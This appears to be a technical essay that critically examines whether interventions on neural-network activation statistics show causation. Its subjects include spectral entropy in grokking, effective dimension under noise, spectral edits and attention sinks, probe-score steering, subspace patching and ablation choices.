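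Within a single pass through a network, causation runs only from earlier layers to later ones. Its direction is less clear for statistics that average over a whole answer. Each word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so activations affect words and words affect later activations. The average activation norm over an answer and the average length of its words could each influence the other, and an experimenter who edits only one of them would see the influence in only one direction.

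Their pessimism is probably justified for variables such as traffic or gross national product, but it is too strong as a general rule, since temperature and pressure satisfy a consistency condition very well.

### What an averaged effect explains

As in the cholesterol example, an averaged effect explains the mean result of one procedure but not the individual results. With equal weights on the three activations, setting the norm to 2 gives an average output of 0, the same as for a network that ignores its activations and always outputs 0.

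A difference between two averages also doesn't show that the statistic was responsible. Take the network y = h₁/‖h‖, whose output depends only on the direction of the activation. Suppose a procedure always uses (0.6, 0.8) to set the norm to 1 and (2, 0) to set it to 2. The output rises from 0.6 to 1, so by the formula for kernels, raising the norm has an effect of 0.4. But the procedure also changed the direction, which accounts for the entire increase, because multiplying an activation by a positive number leaves the output unchanged.

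For the norm, the experimenter can prevent this by using the same mix of directions at every length. With such a kernel, the effect of the norm in this network is zero, as it should be. Spectral entropy has no equally obvious solution. Even with all the singular vectors fixed, a large matrix can have many sets of singular values with the same entropy. To compare two entropies, the experimenter has to decide which set at one entropy corresponds to a given set at the other, and the entropy formula does not determine that choice.

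## Entropy, dimension and spectrum as claimed causes of learning and performance

In three studies from 2026, researchers changed how a network's activations spread over different directions, and concluded that the spread affects how the network learns, classifies or distributes its attention. One group mixed the activations of different training examples, one researcher added noise, and another group edited singular values. Mixing and noise are poor ways of setting a statistic, because they also change many other things that could explain the results. Editing singular values is far more precise, but it doesn't show that any single number describing the spectrum is a cause.

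### Entropy and delayed generalization

*Grokking* is a delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing. A small network may fit every training example after a few hundred steps, yet do no better than chance on new examples until thousands of steps later. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* that the jump depends on a fall in spectral entropy.

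They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97 (to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 97), using 1,881 of the 9,409 possible sums. Every 200 steps they measured the entropy of the activations just before the output layer, as a fraction of its maximum. Across ten runs with different random starting weights, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 by the time the network got 99% of new sums right, which took 14,360 steps on average. Entropy explained about half of the variance in how long a run still had to go, compared with 7% for the norm of the weights.

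To test whether the fall in entropy matters, they mixed each activation zᵢ with the next one in the batch:

z̃ᵢ = 0.9zᵢ + 0.1zᵢ₊₁

Truong and colleagues then trained the network to give the right answer for example i from both zᵢ and z̃ᵢ. All ten mixed runs still generalized, but they took 5,020 steps longer on average (p = 0.044). When they also rescaled the weights so that the weight norm followed the same path as in the unmixed runs, the delay was 8,304 steps, and 28 of 30 runs generalized. They conclude that the fall in entropy, not the growth of the norm, is the main driver of generalization in this setting.

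But mixing doesn't raise the entropy by itself. If neighbouring examples in a batch are unrelated, mixing turns a covariance matrix Σ into (0.9² + 0.1²)Σ = 0.82Σ. Every eigenvalue shrinks by 18%, so their shares and the entropy stay the same. Any difference in entropy between the mixed and unmixed runs must therefore come from the network learning differently. If mixing slowed learning for some other reason, the entropy would also have stayed high for longer, since it normally falls as the network learns. The experiment can't distinguish this from a delay caused by the high entropy.

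Mixing also does not reliably keep activations spread out. The technique in *Manifold Mixup* (2018) mixes both hidden activations and their labels, and it reduces the number of directions in which each class's activations vary.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge much of this, listing altered gradients, changes in the optimizer's running estimates and interactions with attention as side effects they did not rule out. They also replaced "causal" with "interventional" in their title, although in one proposition they still call the fall in entropy "the primary causal driver of generalisation". These side effects are a serious concern because many kinds of interference with training disrupt grokking. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) confined the training of a network with about 290,000 parameters to 16 directions learned from an earlier run. None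 of the 12 runs generalized, but confining training to 16 random directions also prevented generalization.

### Problems with the grokking statistics

The p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.09, so the evidence that mixing alone causes a delay is fairly weak. (The reported averages also differ by 5,060 steps, not 5,020, though this hardly matters.)

The result with matched norms has a much smaller p-value, 0.00005, but it compares 28 runs that had both mixing and rescaling with ten runs that had neither. Without a group that had only rescaling, we can't tell how much of the delay came from rescaling. The delay was over 3,000 steps longer than with mixing alone, which is some reason to suspect that rescaling contributed. Matching the norm therefore doesn't show that the norm is unimportant. A companion paper by the same group, *The Norm-Separation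 Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), explains the delay by the time training takes to shrink the weights from a high-norm memorizing solution to a low-norm general one. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of the norm as unclear, because the norm might instead fall after the network has found an efficient solution.

Truong and colleagues also argue that norm and entropy carry independent information because their correlation is only −0.248. The confidence interval they give for this correlation, −0.049 to 0.050, doesn't include −0.248. That interval is the range of correlations we would expect from 1,556 independent measurements of two unrelated quantities. Their 1,556 measurements came from only ten runs, so they aren't independent.

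Truong and colleagues say that entropy falls below 0.609 before generalization in every run, but they calculated that threshold by averaging the entropy at the moment of generalization. Unless every run has the same value, some must generalize while their entropy is still above the average. In a replication with five runs, three did so, at 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654. The reported lead time of 1,020 steps is based on a different criterion, a drop of more than 0.05 over five measurements. On a second task, composing permutations of five objects, this drop came before generalization in only five of ten runs, which Truong and colleagues attribute to how quickly those networks learned.

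They also say that mixing prevents the entropy from falling below the threshold. If so, all ten mixed runs generalized without crossing it, and crossing it isn't necessary for generalization. Otherwise, mixing only delayed the fall.

### Low entropy without generalization

Low entropy doesn't guarantee generalization. Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but after 80,000 steps it still got almost no new sums right. A transformer on the same task generalized after about 1,600 steps.

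The difference probably lies in which directions the activations occupied. Transformers that learn modular addition represent numbers with sine and cosine waves, which turn addition into rotation around a circle. Truong and colleagues measured how closely the main directions of the activations matched these waves. In the transformer trained on addition modulo 97, the match rose from 0.115 to about 0.62 as the entropy fell. In the perceptron, it never exceeded 0.052. Both networks reached low entropy, but only the transformer's activations had the structure that the task requires. This makes the wave structure a strong rival to entropy, although the comparison isn't a clean test of realization independence because the two networks also differ in architecture.

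A better experiment would train two versions of one transformer, each with an extra loss term that pulls the entropy down to a chosen value. The term would concentrate the activations in the wave directions in the first version, and to the same degree in random directions in the second. If low entropy itself promotes generalization, both versions should generalize faster. If only the first does, the wave structure is responsible. Truong and colleagues report that they couldn't design a clean experiment to separate the effects of entropy and wave structure, because training changes both together. The extra loss term would have side effects, but they would be similar in both versions.

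### Effective dimension and noise

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, makes a causal claim about effective dimension, measured with the participation ratio. He trained three image classifiers, ResNet18, ResNet34 and DenseNet121, to sort small photographs into ten classes. He then added random noise to their activations just before the final layer. More noise raised the dimension and lowered accuracy. Across 21 measurements on the three networks, the correlation between the change in dimension and the change in accuracy was −0.94.

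At the highest noise level, ResNet18's dimension rose by 219 from 9.8, but its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. ResNet34 gained 217 dimensions and lost 1.7 points, while DenseNet121 gained 666 dimensions and lost 75.7 points. If DenseNet121 had lost accuracy at the same rate per added dimension as ResNet18, it would have lost less than 5 points. Nearly all the variation in accuracy therefore came from DenseNet121, which makes the pooled correlation hard to interpret.

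Some arithmetic shows how noise can raise the dimension so much while doing so little harm. Suppose a layer has 512 units, but its activations vary in only ten directions, with a variance of 3 in each. The participation ratio is 10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 adds a variance of 0.36 in all 512 directions, which gives

PR = (10 × 3.36 + 502 × 0.36)² / (10 × 3.36² + 502 × 0.36²) ≈ 258.

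This is close to the 229 that Yadav measured in ResNet18. The dimension is about 26 times higher, but in the ten directions that carry information, the signal still has about eight times the variance of the noise. If we instead add noise with a variance of 3 to only those ten directions, half of the variance is noise, but the dimension is still 10.

So noise can raise the dimension with little effect on the signal, or overwhelm the signal without changing the dimension. Accuracy probably depends on how strong the noise is in the directions the final layer uses, which the participation ratio doesn't measure.

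DenseNet121 fits this explanation. A participation ratio computed from a finite sample is usually too low, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give an approximate formula for the value researchers should expect:

1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ,

where P is the number of inputs, Q the number of units and γ the true dimension. For pure noise in a very large space, the last term is close to zero. With Yadav's standard sample of 2,000 images and the 1,024 units of DenseNet121, pure noise would give 677. The measured value was 676. The noise had probably swamped the activations almost completely, and accuracy had fallen to about 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. For ResNet18, which has 512 units, pure noise would give about 408, well above the measured 229.

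The same amount of noise was therefore probably much larger relative to DenseNet121's activations than to ResNet18's. Yadav instead argues that the noise spread through DenseNet121's many skip connections, which pass activations directly from earlier layers to later ones. But he added the noise after all of those connections, so it couldn't have spread through them.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) instead treats this effect of noise as a measurement error. It notes that noise of equal strength in every direction pulls the participation ratio towards the total number of dimensions, and it corrects for this before comparing networks.

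### The same dimension by other means

Yadav also tried four types of noise on ResNet18 and found a strong negative correlation between dimension and accuracy for each, from −0.91 to −0.99. He concludes that the relationship doesn't depend on the type of noise. But these correlations show only that dimension rises and accuracy falls as each type of noise gets stronger. To see whether the type matters, the table compares different types at a similar dimension. It also includes Yadav's experiments with principal component analysis (PCA), in which he kept only the directions of greatest variance.

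| Edit to ResNet18's activations | Effective dimension | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 | 51.7 | −0.43 |
| Dropout (setting half of the entries to zero) | 51.3 | −0.86 |
| Setting 10% of the entries to extreme values | 54.0 | −0.41 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 56.1 | −0.49 |
| PCA, keeping nine components | 8.1 | −0.05 |
| PCA, keeping eight components | 7.4 | −3.02 |

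At a dimension of about 51, dropout reduced accuracy twice as much as uniform noise. The difference is only 0.43 points, and repeated measurements of the same edit sometimes differed by over 0.1, so we should treat it with caution. More strikingly, in the PCA results, lowering the dimension by 2.4 reduced accuracy twice as much as raising it by 219. Almost all of the loss from lowering it came from going from nine components to eight, probably because the averages of ten classes span nine dimensions once we subtract the overall mean. The ninth component would then carry information about the classes even though it adds little to the variance.

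Yadav describes the PCA experiment as confirming causation in the other direction, because accuracy held steady when he lowered the dimension slightly. But if a higher dimension reduced accuracy, a lower one should have improved it. We would expect steady accuracy if dimension had no effect.

Comparisons between networks don't support a simple causal claim either. Among 52 image classifiers, those with a higher dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of up to 0.75 after controlling for model size. Among eight language models that classified sentences by sentiment, the correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.96. Training choices can also change dimension without a matching change in performance. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), larger batches and stronger weight decay raised the effective rank of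 the matrix that turns activations into word scores, but didn't reliably improve performance.

Adding noise is therefore an ambiguous way to set dimension. The final layer of ResNet18 computes ten class scores, each a weighted sum of 512 numbers, so at least 502 directions have no effect on any score. Noise confined to those directions could raise the dimension above 200 without changing any answer, so effective dimension can't satisfy realization independence for accuracy at this layer. To resolve the ambiguity, an experiment could add noise only to the directions that affect the scores and vary its strength, while using the other directions to hold the dimension constant. If accuracy falls as much as before, damage to the signal explains Yadav's results.

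Dimension can still matter when a task requires a certain number of directions. *When the Gradient Sees Rank* (2026) trained matrices to store pairs of items and capped their rank, the number of independent directions they can use. An 8 × 8 matrix that had to store four pairs recovered almost nothing with a cap of three and 97% of the items with a cap of four. This is a better experiment than adding noise because training was free to choose the directions, so the failure at three wasn't due to a bad choice by the experimenters. The matrix needs a rank of at least four for this task, but that rank isn't sufficient, since a random matrix of rank four would recall nothing.

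### Spectra and attention sinks

The spectral edits in *Before Attention Sinks Form* are much more controlled. The researchers collect the activations at all positions of a prompt into a matrix and subtract the average row. They then change the 32 largest singular values by

log σ′ = log σ + ηd,

where d is a list of numbers specifying how much each singular value should rise or fall relative to the others, and η is the dose. They rescale the result so that the sum of the squares stays the same. The singular vectors and the average row don't change. Because the layer has already computed its attention, only later layers can respond.

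For the language models Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, d is the average difference in spectrum between prompts close to forming a sink and prompts further from it. For GPT-OSS, it is the difference between prompts with strong and weak sinks in later layers. The researchers compared the effect of pushing along d with that of pushing the opposite way. They then did the same for random edits of equal size, measured as a fraction of the activations' total length.

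| Model | Size of edit | Effect on later sink strength | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5% | −0.005 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | −0.008 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | −0.017 | 0.015 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 2.5% | −0.015 | 0.031 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 5% | −0.030 | 0.031 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 10% | −0.050 | 0.046 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.5% | +0.056 | 0.046 |

The GPT-OSS result is the most convincing, because the researchers fixed every detail of the experiment in advance and the effect was positive on all 30 new prompts. In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, later sinks became weaker when the researchers made the spectrum more like that of a prompt about to form a sink. So imposing the spectrum that naturally precedes a sink doesn't promote one. *Before Attention Sinks Form* therefore rejects the idea that the spectrum is a single axis leading towards a sink.

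In GPT-OSS, the learned direction had an effect of 0.0563, barely outside the middle 95% of random effects, which ranged from −0.0554 to 0.0555. The p-value of 0.046 means that about two of the 64 random directions did at least as well. The random edits also change the spectrum, so the comparison shows that the learned change is unusual among spectral changes, but not that spectral changes matter more than other kinds. The random edits matched the learned edit in size but not in resulting entropy, so we can't tell from this experiment whether entropy has an effect.

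A further experiment on GPT-OSS comes closer to testing different realizers. The researchers made the same edit one or two layers earlier and let the network carry it forward. At the original layer, the change in the spectrum along d was still about 100% or 96% of its original size, and the activations had moved further than under the direct edit. Yet the effect on attention in the next layer collapsed or changed sign. The intervening layers had rotated the change, so its cosine similarity with the direct edit was only 0.81 or 0.65. So nearly the same shift along d had very different effects depending on the directions of the activations. The researchers didn't compare these earlier edits with random ones, but the result is strong evidence against the position along d being a sufficient cause.

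### Massive activations as a rival cause

The main rival explanation concerns the activation at the first position in the prompt, where sinks usually form. In the middle layers of many language models, it becomes thousands of times larger than the activations at other positions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a *massive activation* forces the spectral entropy down. If M is its squared norm and R is the sum of the squared norms at all other positions, the largest singular value accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the energy. When M is 99 times R, that share is at least 99%, so the entropy is close to zero.

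Removing the contribution that creates the massive activation in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B kept the entropy around 0.5 bits instead of letting it fall to 0.02, and it eliminated the sinks. A massive activation could therefore cause both the low entropy and the sinks.

This can't be the whole explanation. In an observational test in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, ten prompts formed sinks at layer 3 of Qwen3 and 40 at layer 7, but the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changes to a model's design can suppress either massive activations or sinks without removing the other. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

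Still, changing the singular values generally changes the activation at the first position, and the interventions didn't hold that activation fixed. Attention compares a query from one position with a key from another. In Qwen2.5, pushing along d reduced the next layer's attention to the first position by about 0.021, and this change varied with how strongly the layer's queries matched that position's key. The edit may therefore work by altering that one activation rather than the spectrum as a whole.

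Swapping the activations at the first position and a later one would help separate these explanations. The swap only reorders the rows of the matrix, so the average row and every singular value stay the same. If the spectrum determines the sink, attention to the first position should not change. If attention falls, something about the activation at that position must matter too. A second experiment would change the spectrum by editing only the other positions. If the learned direction still affected sinks more than random ones did, its effect could not depend entirely on the first position's activation.

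## Steering a language model to a chosen probe score

A linear probe's score is much easier to set than an entropy or a dimension. If v is a unit vector and h is an activation, the score is the projection v·h, and the activation

h′ = h + (t − v·h)v

has a score of exactly t, because v·v = 1. No shorter edit reaches that score. But we can then add any vector w that is orthogonal to v, however long, and the score stays at t because v·w = 0.

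Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the network computes y = h₁. The activation (1, 0) has a score of 0.6 and gives an output of 1. The table shows three ways to get a score of 2.

| Procedure | Activation | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering along v | (1.84, 1.12) | 2 | 1.84 |
| Patching the second unit from another run | (1, 1.75) | 2 | 1 |
| Using a different prompt | (0, 2.5) | 2 | 0 |

The edit doesn't have to be along v, either, since adding the right multiple of any vector not orthogonal to v also produces the target score. So two researchers can use the same probe and target score and still write different activations into the network.

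### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found directions that classify statements as true or false about equally well but differ greatly in their causal effect. They recorded activations of Llama 2 models on simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and trained several kinds of probe, including logistic regression, a standard classifier, and a "mass-mean" probe. The mass-mean probe uses the difference Δ between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones.

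For the causal test, the model read two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE and then had to label a third. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement. They scaled the direction so that adding it would give the average false statement the same score from that probe as the average true one. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities, the effect in the 13-billion-parameter model was 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for mass-mean. Subtracting the directions from true statements gave 0.19 and 0.90.

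The logistic-regression edit is scaled to raise the logistic-regression score w·h by w·Δ, where w is the logistic-regression direction. The mass-mean edit adds Δ itself, so it raises the score by the same amount. Yet one edit has about six times the effect of the other, so the score does not satisfy realization independence. The mass-mean edit is longer unless the two directions coincide, which may explain part of the gap, but the score does not determine an edit's length either.

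Marks and Tegmark explain why a good classifier can be a poor direction for steering. Suppose truth moves an activation along (1, 0), while the topic of the statement moves it along (1, 1). A classifier that uses (1, −1) is unaffected by the topic and separates true from false perfectly. The shortest edit that raises its score by 1 adds (0.5, −0.5), but changing the statement from false to true adds (1, 0). If later layers use the first unit, the edit has only half the intended effect.

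The gap is much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. With the same training data, the effects on false statements were 0.55 and 0.58, and logistic regression did better on true ones. In the smaller model, a mass-mean direction had an effect of 0.70 even though it came from nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next word or the hundredth most likely. This direction may have worked because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements. So an edit can make a model label false statements as true without acting on a representation of truth.

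*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a network could come to use a truth direction. In the training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so telling true from false helps the network predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer transformer first memorizes individual facts and only later separates true from false along a line. This is good evidence that networks can have a useful truth direction, but it doesn't establish which of several accurate probes matches that direction in a large model.

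### A probe for kinds of reasoning

A probe can be perfectly accurate without detecting the property it was designed to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 questions to the language model Qwen3-14B. Each question called for deduction, generalizing from examples or choosing the best explanation. A probe at layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But the questions for each type came from a different dataset, and a probe trained to identify the dataset was also 100% accurate.

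Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations whatever they could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing would give 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the whole separation, which goes a little too far. Each type of reasoning corresponded to exactly one dataset, so removing the differences between datasets also removes the differences between types of reasoning, whether or not the network represents those types. They acknowledge that this step may have removed genuine signal. The fair conclusion is that the probe provides no evidence of separate reasoning modes.

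They also steered the model from one supposed mode towards another on questions it had got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with 31.7% for random vectors of the same length, and five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the targeted one (p = 0.286). The test used at most 15 questions, so the difference is about one question. The result gives no reason to think the direction matters, but a test this small could easily have missed a moderate effect.

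Random vectors are a useful control, but they don't reach the same score as the targeted edit. Qwen3-14B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.014 with any given direction. A random edit therefore moves the score only about 1% as far as a targeted edit of the same length. If the targeted edit does better, its direction matters, but testing whether the score is the reason requires comparing edits that reach the same score in different ways.

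### Turning an activation or lengthening it

The projection of an activation h onto v depends on both the length of h and the angle θ between h and v, since v·h = ‖h‖ cos θ. An activation with length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 has a score of 2. We can raise the score to 4 by doubling the length or by turning the activation until the cosine is 0.4.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tested the effects of changing an activation's direction and length separately. They asked three language models questions such as which month comes four months after March. They then replaced the direction of the activation at the last word with the average direction for a different answer, keeping its length the same. In roughly the last third of the layers, this shifted the models' preference towards the other answer. Changing the length to the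 other answer's average while keeping the original direction had almost no effect at any layer.

They suggest that the models' final step explains the difference. This step multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a score for every possible next word, so doubling the activation doubles all the scores and keeps their order, while changing its direction can reorder them. Two late-layer edits could therefore reach the same probe score while only one changes the answer.

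The comparison is probably less even than it looks. Every question ended in the same word, so the average lengths for different months were probably similar, and changing one to another would have been a small edit. Zhang and colleagues made a much larger edit, cutting activations in late layers to a tenth of their length, and this severely reduced reasoning ability. Direction also doesn't account for everything in earlier layers. Adding the difference between two months' average activations at the starting month changed the answer, but turning the activation towards the new month without changing its length had little effect.

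### Similar directions and related behaviours

If a score determined a behaviour, we could predict how steering one behaviour would affect another. An edit of length c along a unit vector vᵢ changes the score on another unit vector vⱼ by c(vᵢ·vⱼ), which is c times the cosine between them. Steering along one direction should then have a large effect on behaviours with similar directions.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested this prediction on four language models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. Each steering direction was the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Across 109 settings chosen in advance, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124 on new questions. This effect was specific to the computed directions. It was close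 to zero for random vectors of the same length, for directions computed after shuffling the labels, and for random vectors adjusted to disturb unrelated prompts by the same amount.

Raj then steered one behaviour at a time and measured the others, using edits of the same length relative to a typical activation at that layer. Across 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between the cosine and the effect was 0.290, which accounts for about 8% of the variance in the ranks. When the signs were ignored, the correlation fell to 0.042. So the cosine weakly predicts whether a second behaviour will increase or decrease, and barely predicts by how much.

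Behaviours may respond differently to the same change in score, which would weaken the overall correlation even if each score fully determined its own behaviour. The effects were also small at most depths, so noise may have hidden part of the pattern. But we would see a similar result if the behaviours depended heavily on parts of the activation that their scores don't measure.

In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) tried to make models answer in verse instead of prose by editing some of their attention heads, the components that move information between positions. They chose the heads either by patching each one and measuring its effect or by training a probe on each one and keeping those with the most accurate probes. In Qwen-14B, adding the average difference between verse and prose activations succeeded 28% of the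 time with heads chosen by patching and 17% with heads chosen by probes, the same rate as with heads chosen at random.

But when they overwrote the activations with a multiple of the verse average, the success rates were 20% for patching and 45% for probes. These rates are averages over many edit strengths and numbers of heads, so they don't compare edits at a matched score. They do show that the editing method can make the same heads look useless or better than any alternative.

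### Patching along a direction

*Subspace patching* changes only part of an activation, often a single direction. To patch along v from run A into run B, the experimenter replaces the activation h_B with

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

Patching in a score from another run uses the same steering formula, with that run's score as the target. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can produce exactly the expected output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. This can happen even though the network did produce the target score on a real input, which makes the patch seem safer than choosing a score by hand.

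They illustrate this with a small network that copies its input. For input x, the three hidden units are (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit is *disconnected*, because it carries the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could change the output but is always zero. Only the third transmits the input to the output. Now suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component in the third unit, gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5, because the difference in the disconnected unit activates the dormant one through the patch.

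The score on v does not determine the output even here. The activation (5, 0, 1) has the same score as (3, 2, 1), about 3.54, but its output is 1. A researcher who only patched between ordinary runs would miss this, because the output then always matches the source input.

Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model is given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands over some milk, and it should name Mary as the recipient. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this method as patching in a transformed set of coordinates. One search covered an MLP layer, which processes each position separately, and another covered the residual stream,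 the running total to which every layer adds its output.

The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that, on average, the patched model preferred the wrong name.

| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
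| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an "interpretability illusion" and the residual-stream direction is genuine. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the layer has learned.

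### The reply and the meaning of "faithful"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that ordinary inputs make activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third unit is the right answer. When Wu and colleagues removed its disconnected part, only 20% of its effect remained, so by this test it would be an illusion too.

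The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to unit length, as the patching formula requires, the third unit keeps its full effect. So does the misleading direction v, because this network has only one output and whatever remains of either direction points along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for the third unit. Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, although it was more informative in GPT-2.

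They also doubt that the MLP direction controls anything important, since patching it changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They rightly warn that a percentage fall in preference can mislead, because a model that goes from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence has lost half its preference without changing its behaviour. But GPT-2 typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and losing 46.7% of that preference, measured in log-odds, would reduce the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often share a signal, and three effects of this size combined would change the answer.

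The two groups mean different things by a faithful explanation. For Makelov and colleagues, a direction is faithful if it represents the concept in the way the model's computation uses it. They admit that nobody has a good definition of the "true" mechanism, and rely on several kinds of evidence, including which components write to the direction and which read from it. For Wu and colleagues, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts the results of interchange interventions. By that standard v is perfectly faithful in the copying network, because patching along it always gives the output for the source input.

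Wu and colleagues add that the network can be seen as computing x − x + x, with two ways of copying the input. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer makes v look like the genuine unit. They think this interpretation is less plausible in a real model, where it would mean mixing components that do different jobs and that many MLP layers contain strong signals that happen to cancel out.

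Wu and colleagues' standard is reasonable for finding out which edits will control a model, but it is too weak for explaining what the unedited model does, because a patch can meet the standard by acting through a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues ask the better question for explaining the unedited model, though they can't always answer it with their test.

Later studies complicate both positions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole activation. The MLP direction in GPT-2 has an effect of 46.7%, compared with −8% for the whole layer, which makes it look suspicious. But the misleading direction in the copying network would pass, because its effect equals that of the whole activation. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues endorse has a larger effect than the whole activation.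 *Parasite Features* (2026) describes similar failures in which the direction that distinguishes the inputs and the direction that steers the output need not be orthogonal. It argues that an alignment between a network and an algorithm can be uniquely identifiable and still depend on a link between two such directions.

Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, because no earlier component can send information around it at that position. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces that are nearly independent of one another, instead of searching for those with the largest effect. This seems sensible, since a search for large effects will favour dormant pathways whenever they increase the effect. Choosing nearly independent subspaces also makes patches less likely to produce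 combinations that the network would never produce on its own, such as (3, 2, 1).

### What a dose-response curve shows

Researchers often steer at several strengths and plot the behaviour against the dose. A smooth rise is weak evidence that the steering direction causes the behaviour, because many directions would produce one. Suppose later layers respond only to the projection onto a unit vector u, and respond linearly. Adding αv, where v is also a unit vector, changes that projection by α(u·v), so the response is a sloped straight line unless u and v are orthogonal. If their cosine is 0.1, steering along v with ten times the dose gives the same curve as steering along u, even though 99% of the edit's squared length lies in directions that don't affect the behaviour.

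A curve does show that moving along v changes the behaviour at this site, over these doses and from these starting activations. The evidence is stronger if reversing the direction reverses the effect, because damage to the model would probably push the behaviour the same way in both cases. In Raj's tests with free-form answers, an AI judge rated sycophancy from 0 to 4. The average was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the average from 1.86 to about 2.08, although the same settings had worked on multiple-choice questions. A curve for one measure of a behaviour may therefore not hold for another.

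Larger edits also have larger side effects. Raj's edits made ordinary text harder for the models to predict, and this harm correlated at 0.819 with the size of the edit. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, note that the same steering coefficient can mean very different things in different methods, so they compare edits by how far they move the activation. When they tried to make four models mention topics such as coffee or chess, editing activations often made the text less coherent than asking for the topic in the prompt. They did not match the prompts and edits on a probe score, but their results are a reason to expect prompting and steering to differ even at the same score.

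Testing more steering strengths along the same direction cannot show whether the probe score itself matters, just as rescaling a single vector could not show that the norm mattered.

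## Ablation as several different interventions

A researcher who removes an attention head or a unit has to choose what to put in its place, because later layers still require a numerical input from each component that feeds into them. "Off" is therefore a coarse value that many different replacements can realize, just as many different activations can have the same norm or probe score. Removing a component is an ambiguous manipulation unless all the replacements have the same effect.

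Researchers mostly use four kinds of replacement. *Zero ablation* sets the component's output to zero, and *mean ablation* sets it to its average over a set of inputs. *Resample ablation* substitutes the component's output on a different, randomly chosen input. *Noise ablation* adds random numbers, usually drawn from a normal distribution, to the output.

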